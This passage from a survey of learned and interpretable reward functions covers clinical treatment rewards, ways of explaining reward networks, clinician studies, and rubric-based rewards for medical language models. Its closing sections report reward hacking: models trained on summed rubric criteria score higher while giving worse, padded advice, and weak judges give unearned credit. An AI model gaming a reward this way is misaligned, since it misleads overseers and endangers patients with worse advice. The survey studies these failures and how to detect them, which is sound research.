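Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, compared the two forms on low blood pressure in MIMIC-III. The data covered 9,404 stays, divided into two-hour steps, with 29 measurements that change over time. They rewarded the patient's predicted next state, as Bica and colleagues did, and used adversarial training, as Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez did.

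They began with simulated sepsis patients, whose reward they had set themselves. When the true reward was a sum of curves, policies from the additive model earned an average of −0.894, close to the best possible policy's −0.883, while those from the linear model earned −6.449. When the true reward was linear, the additive model lost almost nothing. The real data had no true reward to compare with, but the two fitted rewards differed sharply.

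| Measurement | Additive reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | Rises above 65, falls after 100 | Rises slightly |
| Lactate | Drops sharply above 2 | Rises |
| Consciousness (Glasgow Coma Scale) | Rises with consciousness | Falls with consciousness |
| Systolic blood pressure | Low at low pressure, still high near 200 | Falls as pressure rises |
| Oxygen in the blood | High below 80, drops above 100 | Rises |
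| Urine output | Much lower below 50 | Higher when output is lower |
| Temperature | Highest from 36 to 38 degrees | Rises with every degree |

Read literally, the linear reward favours patients in a coma with high lactate and failing kidneys. Chang and colleagues suspect this happens because the model can only fit straight lines. Where a relationship in the data is curved, the fit can approximate it by changing the signs on other, correlated measurements. Mean and systolic pressure are an obvious example, since they rise and fall together but have opposite signs in the linear reward. Their combined effect may be reasonable even if one of the signs is not, which a reader would miss by checking the weights one at a time. Curves for closely related measurements need the same caution.

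The additive reward also has faults. It gives high scores to blood oxygen below 80, a heart rate of 20 and a systolic pressure near 200. Chang and colleagues attribute the systolic error to a modelling method that leaves the curve flat at the top. These are serious errors in a reward for drugs that raise blood pressure, because the systolic curve would not penalize a policy for raising the pressure too far. The resulting policy did choose higher doses than the clinicians, but Chang and colleagues suggest this may instead be because their simulator needs large doses before it predicts any change.

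Chang and colleagues judged most of the curves against normal ranges from sources such as the Mayo Clinic, Healthline and WebMD. For mean pressure and lactate, they also had a reward designed by clinicians. Agreement with a normal range makes a curve plausible, but it does not show that these doctors were aiming at that range. The check also risks being circular, because an analyst who accepts every curve that matches the guidelines and dismisses the rest as artefacts will never discover where doctors do depart from the guidelines.

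An additive model also cannot penalize one problem more heavily because another is present. Suppose low blood pressure alone should score −1, low urine output alone −1, and both together −4. If all four combinations, including neither problem, are equally common, the closest additive reward gives −1.5 for either problem alone and −3.5 for both. It overstates the penalty for each single problem and understates the penalty for the combination, which should worry a doctor most. Adding a surface for selected pairs of measurements would fix this, but there would be more plots to read.

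### Why matching clinicians is weak evidence

The linear and additive rewards differ on coma, lactate and urine output, yet their policies matched the clinicians' actions almost equally often, in 74.8% and 74.7% of cases. The match rate therefore could not show whether a reward favored consciousness or unconsciousness.

Part of the explanation is that Chang and colleagues penalised the policy for departing from a direct copy of the clinicians' behaviour, reducing this penalty to zero over the first half of training. Without the penalty, matching for the additive model fell to 12.9%, compared with about 6% for a random choice among the 16 possible dose combinations. The penalty acts directly on the policy, which can therefore pick up the clinicians' habits even when the reward is wrong, so the 74.7% match cannot be credited to the reward. The drop to 12.9% does not prove that the reward contributed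 nothing, because the reward and policy are trained together and both may go wrong without the penalty.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's results support the same conclusion. Before they fitted a reward, their starting policy, which imitated clinicians, already matched 73.7% of the clinicians' actions. After reward learning, the figure was 71.1% with a neural network and 64.4% with the tree.

The test also covers only the situations that the clinicians' own treatment produced. A policy that acts differently soon leads to patient conditions that the records don't cover, so there is nothing to compare it with. And when a few actions dominate the records, a policy can omit a whole class of drug and lose little accuracy. Chang and colleagues' linear reward led to a policy that prescribed fluids but never vasopressors, and this policy still had the highest match with the clinicians' actions.

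### Strict priorities

All the forms so far let a large enough gain on one outcome make up for a loss on another. But a doctor may insist on a safe blood count before considering the size of the tumour. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) models such rules with several reward functions in order of priority. The second counts only if the options are about equal on the first.

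What counts as "about equal" depends on a threshold ε, which the method learns together with the rewards. The probability that option x is significantly better than y on the first reward is

P(x better than y on r₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁(x) − r₁(y) − ε₁)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a hurdle added. The decision passes to the second reward with the probability that neither x nor y wins on the first.

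This can be applied to the running example, with survival first, side effects second and no random error. Treatment A leads B by 5 percentage points of survival. If the threshold is 2 points, A wins regardless of side effects. If it is 10 points, B wins because it has fewer side effects.

A threshold of 6 points creates a cycle of preferences if we add a treatment C with 50% survival and even fewer side effects than B. B beats A and C beats B, both on side effects, but A beats C because their 10-point difference in survival exceeds the threshold. No single score can produce such a cycle. These preferences may accurately describe how people choose, but they are awkward as a goal for a treatment policy because none of the three treatments is best.

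The paper's cancer example simulates chemotherapy that shrinks the tumour but lowers the white blood cell count. The true first priority was an average count of at least five, and the second was a small tumour. From 1,000 preference pairs, the priority model predicted new preferences with 92.4% accuracy, against 89.1% for a single reward. The simulated experts preferred the outcomes of the priority model's policy to those of the clinicians' policy 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the single-reward policy and 75.1% for the best possible policy. In a direct comparison, the priority model's policy beat the single-reward policy 69% of the time, but with an uncertainty of 15 points over five repetitions. The simulated preferences were built to follow the priority model, and its advantage shrank when a single reward generated them instead.

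The transplant example uses real decisions. Hüyük and colleagues took about 2.45 million comparisons from the allocation of 3,942 livers in the United States in 2019. They described each patient by need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days of life the transplant would add). A single weighted sum gave

r = 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need

so one extra day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. The priority model put almost all the weight of its first reward on need and almost all the weight of its second on benefit. It implied that no gain in benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. Under the weighted sum, about 104 extra days of benefit would be enough.

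Here, "could not outweigh" means that once the gap in need passes 65 days, the needier patient wins more than half the time, not every time. The fitted formula implies that a patient with 120 days less need but an enormous benefit would still win roughly 30% of comparisons with the needier patient.

It is also unclear whose priorities the fitted order reflects. The national transplant network offers livers first to the sickest patients, as ranked by a standard score, and the patients' clinicians then accept or decline partly on the expected benefit. Hüyük and colleagues take the fitted order's agreement with this procedure as support for the model. But the order may describe the allocation rules, and the clinicians who work under those rules might choose quite differently if left to themselves.

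### What readability costs in accuracy

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's figures of 64.4% for the tree and 71.1% for the network do not isolate the effect of readability, because the two rewards had different inputs. The tree had only five features, because more would have created too many combinations. The researchers suspect that its features and cut-offs could not capture the extreme cases, since most of the serious mismatches occurred at high doses. They also tried to summarise the network's reward with an ordinary tree of 243 groups, but the typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, too large for a tree of that size to replace the network.

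With all 29 measurements, Chang and colleagues found no comparable loss, and their additive reward matched clinicians about as often as any model they tried. Bica and colleagues' weighted sum reached 83.4% on the antibiotic decisions, against 75.3% for a neural network method that also used the patient's history. However, the methods differed in other ways besides readability, and how often a model matches clinicians is a poor measure of its reward. All of these clinical results come from one hospital's records, so they don't independently confirm each other.

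The loss in performance is clearer in games, where the true score is known. Kalra and Brown compared trees with a neural network on two Atari games whose inputs are images. A tree can take its reward from the single group that a state most probably belongs to, which lets a reader trace the reward through a few tests, or it can average over all groups, which hides where the reward came from. In Breakout, policies trained on the network's reward scored 48.9, compared with 29.3 for the best averaged tree and 16.6 for the best traceable tree. In Beam Rider, the corresponding scores were 254.9, 94.9 and 64.1.

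Hospital measurements resemble Chang and colleagues' data more than they resemble video frames, which gives some reason to expect that readable reward functions will have a smaller disadvantage in medicine. A reward function's size also affects how easy it is to read. Kalra and Brown found a tree with four levels of tests hard to interpret even when its policies performed well, and 29 curves or 73 weights are also a lot for a busy clinician to read.

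## Explaining a reward function that is a neural network

A hospital may still want a neural network as its reward function because there are too many measurements for a readable form, or because another group has already trained the network. An analyst then has to explain the trained network by varying its inputs and recording how the reward changes. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed they were the first to apply such methods to a reward function, since earlier work had explained policies.

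We might expect a reward to be easier to understand than a policy, because an aim is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. A taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict the driver's turns but knows the car is going to the airport. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that when a trained policy behaves badly, the cause may be the reward or the training. Examining the reward directly helps to tell which. In a hospital, waiting for the policy to behave badly would also expose patients to the fault.

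### Gradients and occlusion

Suppose that a network rewards each hour of a patient's stay, and that its response to mean blood pressure m happens to follow

R(m) = 10 / (1 + exp(−(m − 65) / 3))

The reward is 0.07 at a pressure of 50, 5 at 65 and 9.93 at 80. The analyst doesn't know the formula behind these values and can obtain only the network's outputs and their derivatives.

Gradient saliency computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each of one patient's measurements, or how fast the reward changes when that measurement changes slightly. The output is a ranking of the measurements or, for an image, a heat map. For a patient with a blood pressure of 65, one extra millimetre of mercury raises the reward by about 0.83. At 50 it adds only 0.02 because the curve is nearly flat there, so the ranking could put blood pressure near the bottom for a patient whose pressure is dangerously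 low. Derivatives also depend on units, as fitted weights do, so an analyst should first multiply each derivative by the usual variation in that measurement.

Occlusion removes the information in one part of the input and measures how much the reward changes. Michaud and colleagues blurred patches of an image. In a table of measurements, an analyst can replace one measurement with a typical value. Replacing a pressure of 50 with 80 raises the reward by 9.9, so occlusion reveals the effect that the gradient did not show.

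Occlusion works poorly when two measurements carry the same information. Suppose another network subtracts 5 points if either the mean or the systolic pressure is low. If a patient has both low, replacing one with a normal value leaves the penalty in place, so occlusion gives each an importance of zero. The altered data are also unrealistic, since a patient could hardly have a normal systolic pressure and a very low mean pressure. The training data contained no such patients, so the network's output for this one is poor evidence of how it scores real people.

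### Inputs made by hand

A saliency map suggests which inputs matter but not how the network combines them. Michaud and colleagues used the map to form a guess, then tested it on inputs they built by hand. Their simplest environment was a grid of 11 by 11 pixels in which an agent earns 1 point for covering a goal block. The block starts at random in the top left or bottom right corner. They trained a network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move. They used the true rewards for training, which made the task easier than learning from noisy human judgments.

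The program behind the grid uses the first image to locate the block and the second to check whether the agent covers it. But the learned network's gradients were far larger for the second image than for the first. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible in the second image and 1 if none is. This shortcut gives the right answer in the original grid because an agent standing on the block hides it. The hand-made images confirmed the guess. With no block anywhere, the output was close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. With two blocks, one of them covered, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many blocks, it was a large negative number.

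A clinical network could contain the same kind of shortcut. If doctors stop measuring lactate once a patient recovers, a missing lactate value predicts recovery, and the network may learn to reward the missing value. A saliency method would at most show that the reward depends on lactate, which intensivists would expect, so it wouldn't reveal the shortcut. Deleting the lactate value from the record of a patient in shock would reveal it if the reward rose.

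Hand-made inputs take time to build and reveal only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. An incorrect output also doesn't always lead to incorrect behaviour. In a grid with two goal blocks, the faulty network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a block and slightly less than 0 for everything else. This difference was enough to send the agent to a block, and policies trained on the network's rewards earned almost the same return as policies trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues expect the network to fail badly in a grid with an object that removes all the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object.

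### Simplifying the reward before plotting it

These tools give equal weight to every change in the output, including changes that could never affect the best policy. Potential-based shaping can fill a plot with such changes. Jenner and Gleave therefore search all the rewards that differ from the network's only by shaping and plot the simplest one instead.

They represent the potential as a table or a small neural network and adjust it by gradient descent until a loss stops falling. One loss is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward between steps, which favours smooth trends. Neither captures everything that makes a reward readable, so they suggest computing several simplified versions and letting the user choose. The search needs only the reward network's outputs, so that network can have any internal structure.

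A model with three patient states shows the benefit. Patients are severely ill, stable or at home, and going home ends the stay. The discount factor is 0.9. The third column of the table gives the reward that a hypothetical network assigns to each step.

| Step | Share of recorded steps | Network's reward | Simplest, weighted by share | Simplest, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe to severe | 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.9 |
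| Severe to stable | 10% | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable to severe | 5% | −4.2 | 0 | −1.9 |
| Stable to stable | 40% | −0.6 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Stable to home | 5% | 4.0 | 10 | 0 |

From the network's rewards, a clinician might conclude that stabilising a patient is worth nearly as much as sending her home, and that an hour of stability is a small failure. The search tries different potentials for the two hospital states. With potentials of −2 for severe illness and −6 for stability, the reward for stabilising a patient becomes 3.4 + 0.9 × (−6) + 2 = 0, and the reward for going home becomes 4 + 6 = 10. The average absolute reward falls from 1.07 to 0.50, the lowest value possible, and the reader has one number to judge instead of five. The network rewards going home, and the discount makes going home sooner worth more.

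The last column shows why the word "simplest" can mislead. If the analyst gives all five steps equal weight, the search finds a reward that penalises time in hospital and relapse and gives nothing for going home. Its average absolute value is 0.76, compared with 2.0 for the reward of 10 for going home. Both versions lead to the same best policy, but a clinician might well approve one and question the other. Jenner and Gleave used equal weights in grids of 100 squares, where the goal occupied a single square and their search largely preserved the original goal reward. In a hospital model with few states, an analyst should show the reader more than one version.

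In those grids, the method recovered something close to the original reward even after Jenner and Gleave had disguised it with random shaping. It worked less well on rewards learned from simulated preferences, which still looked noisy afterwards, and a reward learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning was even further from the true reward. They also tried the method on a standard control task in which a car must climb out of a valley, where it removed the shaping cleanly from the true reward but left noise in the learned ones. They conclude that the remaining noise is probably a real error in the learned reward. A plot that is still noisy after simplification is therefore useful evidence that the network's reward is wrong.

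The simplified reward has the same best policy as the original network in theory, but a training algorithm may find that policy more easily with one than with the other. Shaping often speeds up learning, so a system trained on the original network could behave differently from one trained on the simplified reward shown in the plot.

### Alternative treatment courses and dose curves

A single step may be too short to judge a treatment. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, compare two stretches of behaviour that start in the same state. Their algorithm picks a point in a recorded trajectory, chooses different actions from there on, and shows the average reward of each version. In their illustration, a car earns +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving towards the next lane. A reader might infer that the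 reward penalises swerving.

Since a trajectory has countless alternatives, the algorithm has to choose one worth showing. It scores each candidate pair on six qualities:

- a large difference in reward
- close similarity between the two versions
- novelty compared with earlier pairs
- a starting point where the policy strongly favours some actions
- an alternative that a policy trained on this reward would plausibly produce
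- brevity

The score is a weighted sum. One search method builds the alternative step by step, trying many continuations. A faster method deviates briefly and then follows the policy.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fire in which an agent rescues seven people and can use an extinguisher. They learned the reward from 1,000 demonstrations, then trained a second neural network to stand in for a human reader. They trained this network on 800 pairs of trajectories, described by 46 hand-made features, and tested how well it predicted the rewards of new trajectories. It did best when trained on pairs from the step-by-step search and worst when trained on randomly generated pairs. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, so the explanations accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in reward.

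A large difference in reward was the most useful of the six qualities, and brevity hardly helped. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking may not hold for people, who can't process dozens of features at once as a neural network can. They tested one reward in one environment, with no human readers.

The method also needs to return the environment to an earlier state. This is impossible with a patient, so a clinical version would have to simulate the alternative treatment, and an error in the simulator could be mistaken for a preference in the reward function. Even with a perfect simulator, one pair can support several explanations. If raising a vasopressor dose leads to a higher reward, the network may be rewarding the resulting blood pressure or the drug itself. A hand-made record with the higher dose but unchanged blood pressure would distinguish these two explanations.

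Shaping also makes the two versions harder to compare when they end in different states. In the three-state model, a severely ill patient who becomes stable earns 3.4 in the next step, and one who stays severely ill earns −0.2. This difference of 3.6 disappears in the simplified reward that counts only going home. An analyst should therefore simplify the reward before comparing excerpts, or let both versions run until the end of the stay.

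If a reward network takes the dose as an input, the analyst can keep a patient's measurements fixed, run the network at each possible dose and plot the results. The curve shows whether the reward rises with the dose and where it stops rising. Averaging the curves over many patients can hide these effects. If the reward rises by 2 points per unit of vasopressor in patients with low blood pressure and falls by 2 in an equal number with normal pressure, the average is a flat line, even though the dose strongly affects the reward in every patient. Plotting a separate curve for each group avoids this.

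A dose curve also includes doses that doctors almost never give to similar patients. Doctors give high doses mainly to the sickest patients, so the high-dose part of a mildly ill patient's curve may rest on no data. The analyst should mark the range of doses that similar patients received. If the network scores only the patient's next state, the analyst also needs a model that predicts this state for each dose, and the curve will include that model's errors as well as the network's.

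### Copying the network into a tree

Distillation replaces the network with a simpler model that imitates it. The analyst collects a large sample of patient states, records the network's reward for each, and fits a decision tree to those rewards. This requires no new preference labels. A clinician can follow the tree's tests from top to bottom.

Michaud and colleagues describe a version by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos, who ranked features by their importance across the whole tree and for individual states. Russell and Santos proposed trusting the explanation if the two rankings agree. Agreement is reassuring, but both rankings come from simplified models of the reward function, which may leave out the same fault.

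A tree can be accurate on average and still omit what the analyst needs to find. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and the tree matches the network perfectly for 99% of patients but is wrong by a full point for the rest. Its mean squared error is only 0.01. If the network wrongly gives those few patients a high reward, training will push the policy towards their condition, but the tree will show nothing unusual. The inaccuracy of Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's tree copy of their hypotension network was easier to see, because its typical error was large.

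Jenner and Gleave object that a distilled model is usually not equivalent to the original reward, whereas their simplified version is equivalent by construction. They are right, but shaping can't reduce a complicated reward to a short list of tests. An analyst could simplify the reward first and then distil the result, so that the tree doesn't use its tests to reproduce shaping. Reporting the tree's remaining error separately for patients with high rewards would then help.

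The copy can also be a set of additive curves. According to *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), curves fitted this way are generally the most accurate additive explanations, but explanations that include interactions tend to be more accurate. An additive copy, like an additive reward, misstates the penalty for problems that are worse in combination.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

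An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the network computes its reward, even if that reward is not medically sensible. When the reward is bad, a faithful explanation should look alarming, but an unfaithful one may look reassuring because it matches what doctors expect.

The basic way to test an explanation is to change the feature it identifies and check whether the reward changes as predicted. With patient data, the test could work as follows.

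1. Turn the explanation into a numerical prediction, such as "raising mean pressure from 50 to 65 adds at least 3 points".
2. Choose patients whose records played no part in producing the explanation.
3. Make the change in each record, together with any measurement that must change with it, such as systolic pressure.
4. Compare the change in reward with the prediction.
5. Change measurements that the explanation treats as unimportant, and check that the reward stays nearly the same.
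6. Repeat the test with a shuffled explanation, to see how often a wrong one would pass.

For the blood pressure curve above, the gradient at 50 predicts that a rise of 15 will add 0.33 points. The actual gain is 4.93, so the explanation fails at the fourth step. The test would be easier to run if blood pressure were changed without the measurements that normally change with it, but the network might then be scoring a patient who could not exist.

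Michaud and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on two Atari games, training a network for each game to predict when the player scores a point. In Breakout, where the player knocks out blocks with a ball, occlusion showed that the predicted reward depended mostly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display at the edge of the screen. That display changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in those pixels. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help predict the reward.

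Michaud and colleagues tested both explanations by removing the score display, and the results supported both. The Breakout network's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier. Without the display, a policy trained on the learned Seaquest reward earned 540 points, 58% of the 934 earned by a policy trained on the true reward. In Breakout, the policy trained on the learned reward earned only 90 points, 35% of the 259 earned with the true reward, even though the learned reward depended sensibly on the ball.

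The comparison is rough because the games differ and the results lack margins of error. Still, someone judging the two rewards by their saliency maps would have trusted the one that did worse, partly because a network can depend on the right features and still score them badly. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their tools could create a false sense of security, since the tools can reveal problems but can't guarantee that none remain.

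### Whether people can use the explanations

A faithful explanation is useful only if the reader draws the right conclusions from it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposed four ways to check this for rewards that are weighted sums. Readers can describe in their own words what the robot is trying to do, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose which of several trajectories the reward would favour, or demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. A demonstration's score is the share of the best possible return that it achieves.

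The demonstration score depends on where the reward's zero lies. If treatment B has a reward of 4.08 and a reader picks treatment A, with a reward of 3.80, the score is 1 − 0.28/4.08 = 0.93. Adding 5 points to every treatment doesn't change their ranking or the gaps between them, but it raises the reader's score to 0.97. Dividing the lost reward by the gap between the best and worst available treatments would avoid this.

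It makes sense to test people's knowledge of a reward function's features separately from their knowledge of the behaviour it produces. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) statistically analysed measures of both and found two components, one for how well people's features and weights matched the system's and one for how well their choices of behaviour matched. A clinician might therefore learn that a reward function puts a high weight on blood pressure and still fail to predict that it will favour a dangerous dose.

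*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that rewards with more features increased people's workload and reduced their understanding. Showing people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity. Grouping related features into broader ones was the next best method, and it also reduced the workload when there were many features.

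*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) automated the grouping. It measured complexity as the number of bits an explanation retains about the features, and distortion as the error in predicting the reward from the groups. Suppose eight equally common types of patient have rewards of −4, −4, −3, −3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Sorting them into two groups, with average rewards of −3.5 and 3.5, reduces the complexity from 3 bits to 1, but every prediction is then off by half a point.

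In experiments with two simple tasks, more complex explanations were associated with a higher workload, and more distorted ones with a poorer understanding of the features. People's ability to predict behaviour was related to distortion in a navigation task but not in a task with more complicated colour displays. An explanation can evidently contain the right information but display it in a way that is hard to understand. For a clinical reward, grouping can also hide the rare patients whose reward is wrong, because the group's average still looks reasonable.

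*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) studied how doctors read plots from a model that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. This was a risk model rather than a reward function, but its curves and two-variable surfaces are read in the same way. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction and then examined eight of these plots. The researchers had chosen four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

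The doctors judged 83% of 360 yes-or-no statements about the plots correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so 83% is the expected score if they knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. They typically felt "certain" that they understood a plot. But they agreed barely more than chance about which plots should stay in the model (0.01 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors had different standards. Some kept doubtful plots and intended to treat the predictions with caution, while others accepted only plots that matched their medical knowledge.

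The doctors could read the plots that contradicted medical knowledge about as well as the others, but they lacked a shared rule for what to do about a suspicious curve. A hospital that wants clinicians to approve a reward by looking at it could agree on such a rule in advance, for instance that any reward for a systolic pressure near 200 must be corrected before use.

Designers may also misjudge what doctors want to see. In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), doctors rated linear approximations of a neural network as the least useful type of evidence, although computer scientists had expected these to affect doctors' confidence about as much as decision trees would. The doctors found information about how the model was trained nearly as useful as details of the data, which the designers had considered too complicated for them.

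Explanations have added little in the better studies of diagnosis. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the saliency map was added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In another experiment, counterfactual explanations led to better understanding and more trust than two alternatives, but the 118 participants were not medical experts, and more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

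A study can test whether explanations help people catch errors only if it includes errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it couldn't test this. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* came closer to doing so. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features and their stated contributions to produce false explanations, and experts checked that none fit a rare but plausible patient. Clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then with the AI's recommendation, and then with the recommendation and a false explanation, without knowing that the explanation was false.

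That design tests whether clinicians notice a bad explanation, not whether they can use an accurate explanation to detect a bad reward. A study of rewards could vary both the reward and the explanation. Half of the clinicians would examine a sound reward, and half would examine one with a known fault, such as a bonus for missing lactate values. Within each half, some would receive a faithful explanation and others a shuffled one. If faithful explanations help, clinicians who receive them should reject the faulty reward much more often than the sound one. If they reject both equally often, the explanations have made them more suspicious but no better at finding the fault.

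Explanations may also help people repair a reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment with a real robot arm in which participants give corrective demonstrations under three conditions: receiving no guidance, watching the robot carry out its current policy, and reading a sentence that identifies the feature the learned reward is uncertain about. The researchers hypothesize that the sentence will lead to more informative demonstrations and so to a better reward. In a clinical version, doctors could read that the existing comparisons don't separate side effects from cost before they make new ones.

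## Reward models that grade medical text

Developers also use reward functions to train language models that answer health questions. These rewards score text, and nobody observes what happens to the patient. Suppose a model tells a parent to take a feverish baby to hospital. The reward depends only on how a grader judges the answer, so it is the same whether or not the parent goes or the baby has a serious infection. An analyst can compare a reward learned from patient records with recorded deaths and recoveries, but has no such outcomes to compare with a reward for text.

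The grader is either a reward model or a language model that applies a rubric. A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a number. Developers usually fit it to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, using two answers in place of two treatments. A rubric is a written list of criteria for one question, and a second language model, called the judge, checks the answer against it. The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

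### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics of this kind as a training signal in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In the most readable version, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall.

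An invented rubric for the message "My baby has a fever" shows how the sum works. It has one essential criterion (say when to seek emergency care), one important criterion (ask the baby's age) and four optional ones (fluids, light clothing, how to take a temperature, and recording it). The weights are 1.0 for the essential criterion, 0.7 for the important one and 0.3 for each optional one, which add up to 2.9. A short answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 1.7/2.9 = 0.59. An answer that leaves out emergency care but meets the other five criteria scores higher, at 1.9/2.9 = 0.66, even though it omits what the parent most needs to know.

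During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, so only differences within the group affect training. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which concerns decisions about hospital inpatients, adds rewards for correct formatting to the rubric score. Once every answer has the right format, they all receive the same formatting reward, and it no longer affects training. An optional reward for step markers, such as numbered lists and transition words, reaches its maximum at three markers, whatever the steps contain.

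Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Models trained this way scored 34.8% on HealthBench with physicians' rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers. Models trained on ratings given without a rubric scored 23.9%. The single rubric-based rating gave the best results overall, but it hides how much each criterion contributed, and seeing those contributions was the main attraction of using a rubric.

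The near-tie between physician-written and model-written rubrics would be useful if it held up, since *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes involving experts in every case as costly and hard to scale. But the same paper cites a benchmark that found a substantial gap between the two. Gunjal and colleagues also used one model, GPT-4o-mini, both to supply the training rewards and to grade the results, so any error it makes consistently would raise both the rewards and the grades.

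### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that the weakness in the fever example occurs in practice on medical questions. The study trained a small language model on a weighted sum of rubric criteria and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each individual conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

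After training, the model's answers were four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. A language model judged both measures, so clinicians did not directly assess the fall in appropriateness. However, two judges from different companies, who saw the answers without a rubric, preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs.

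The researchers saw the problem in the reward before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed under both the usual sum and an alternative they call ProRubric.

| Edit to the answer | Change in summed reward | Change in ProRubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
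| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

When criteria are simply summed, a model can omit the key advice and still score higher by naming one more item. ProRubric groups related criteria and gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. It also adds a failure clause to each group, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's credit if it applies. In the fever example, suppose emergency care and the baby's age form one group and the four optional criteria form another. The short answer still scores 0.59, but the answer without emergency care falls to 1.2/2.9 = 0.41.

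ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit still adds up across groups, so adding material still raises the score. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, instead gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10. This penalises very thin answers, but any 10 criteria meet the threshold, so a model can still make up for a missed referral by meeting other criteria.

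Answer length explained little of the loss in appropriateness, although recent evaluations on HealthBench do penalise longer answers. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, which was 27.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised it to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Training a model to imitate the sample answers in the same dataset, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The medical content of the data was therefore sound, and optimising the reward caused the loss.

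The judge's mistakes are a separate problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak judge and had three stronger language models check the criteria it had just begun to mark as met. Early in medical training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

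The judges' most common error, in 33% of cases, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. They also inferred claims that the answer never made. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a high score given when the required information or action is absent, and reports gains on medical tasks from checking for that content explicitly.

Even with the better judge, graders who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the untrained one. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out, since completeness improved while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. The regrouping experiment suggests that adding up the criteria also contributes. Regrouping recovered only a third of the loss, so both explanations are probably partly right.

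### Reading a reward model that has no named criteria

Unlike a rubric, a reward model doesn't give the reader a list of criteria to check, so an analyst must first discover what it responds to. One way to do this is with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activations from a few active features at a time. Because each feature is active for only some texts, a person can often tell what those texts have in common and name the feature.

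Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply the idea to preference data as follows.

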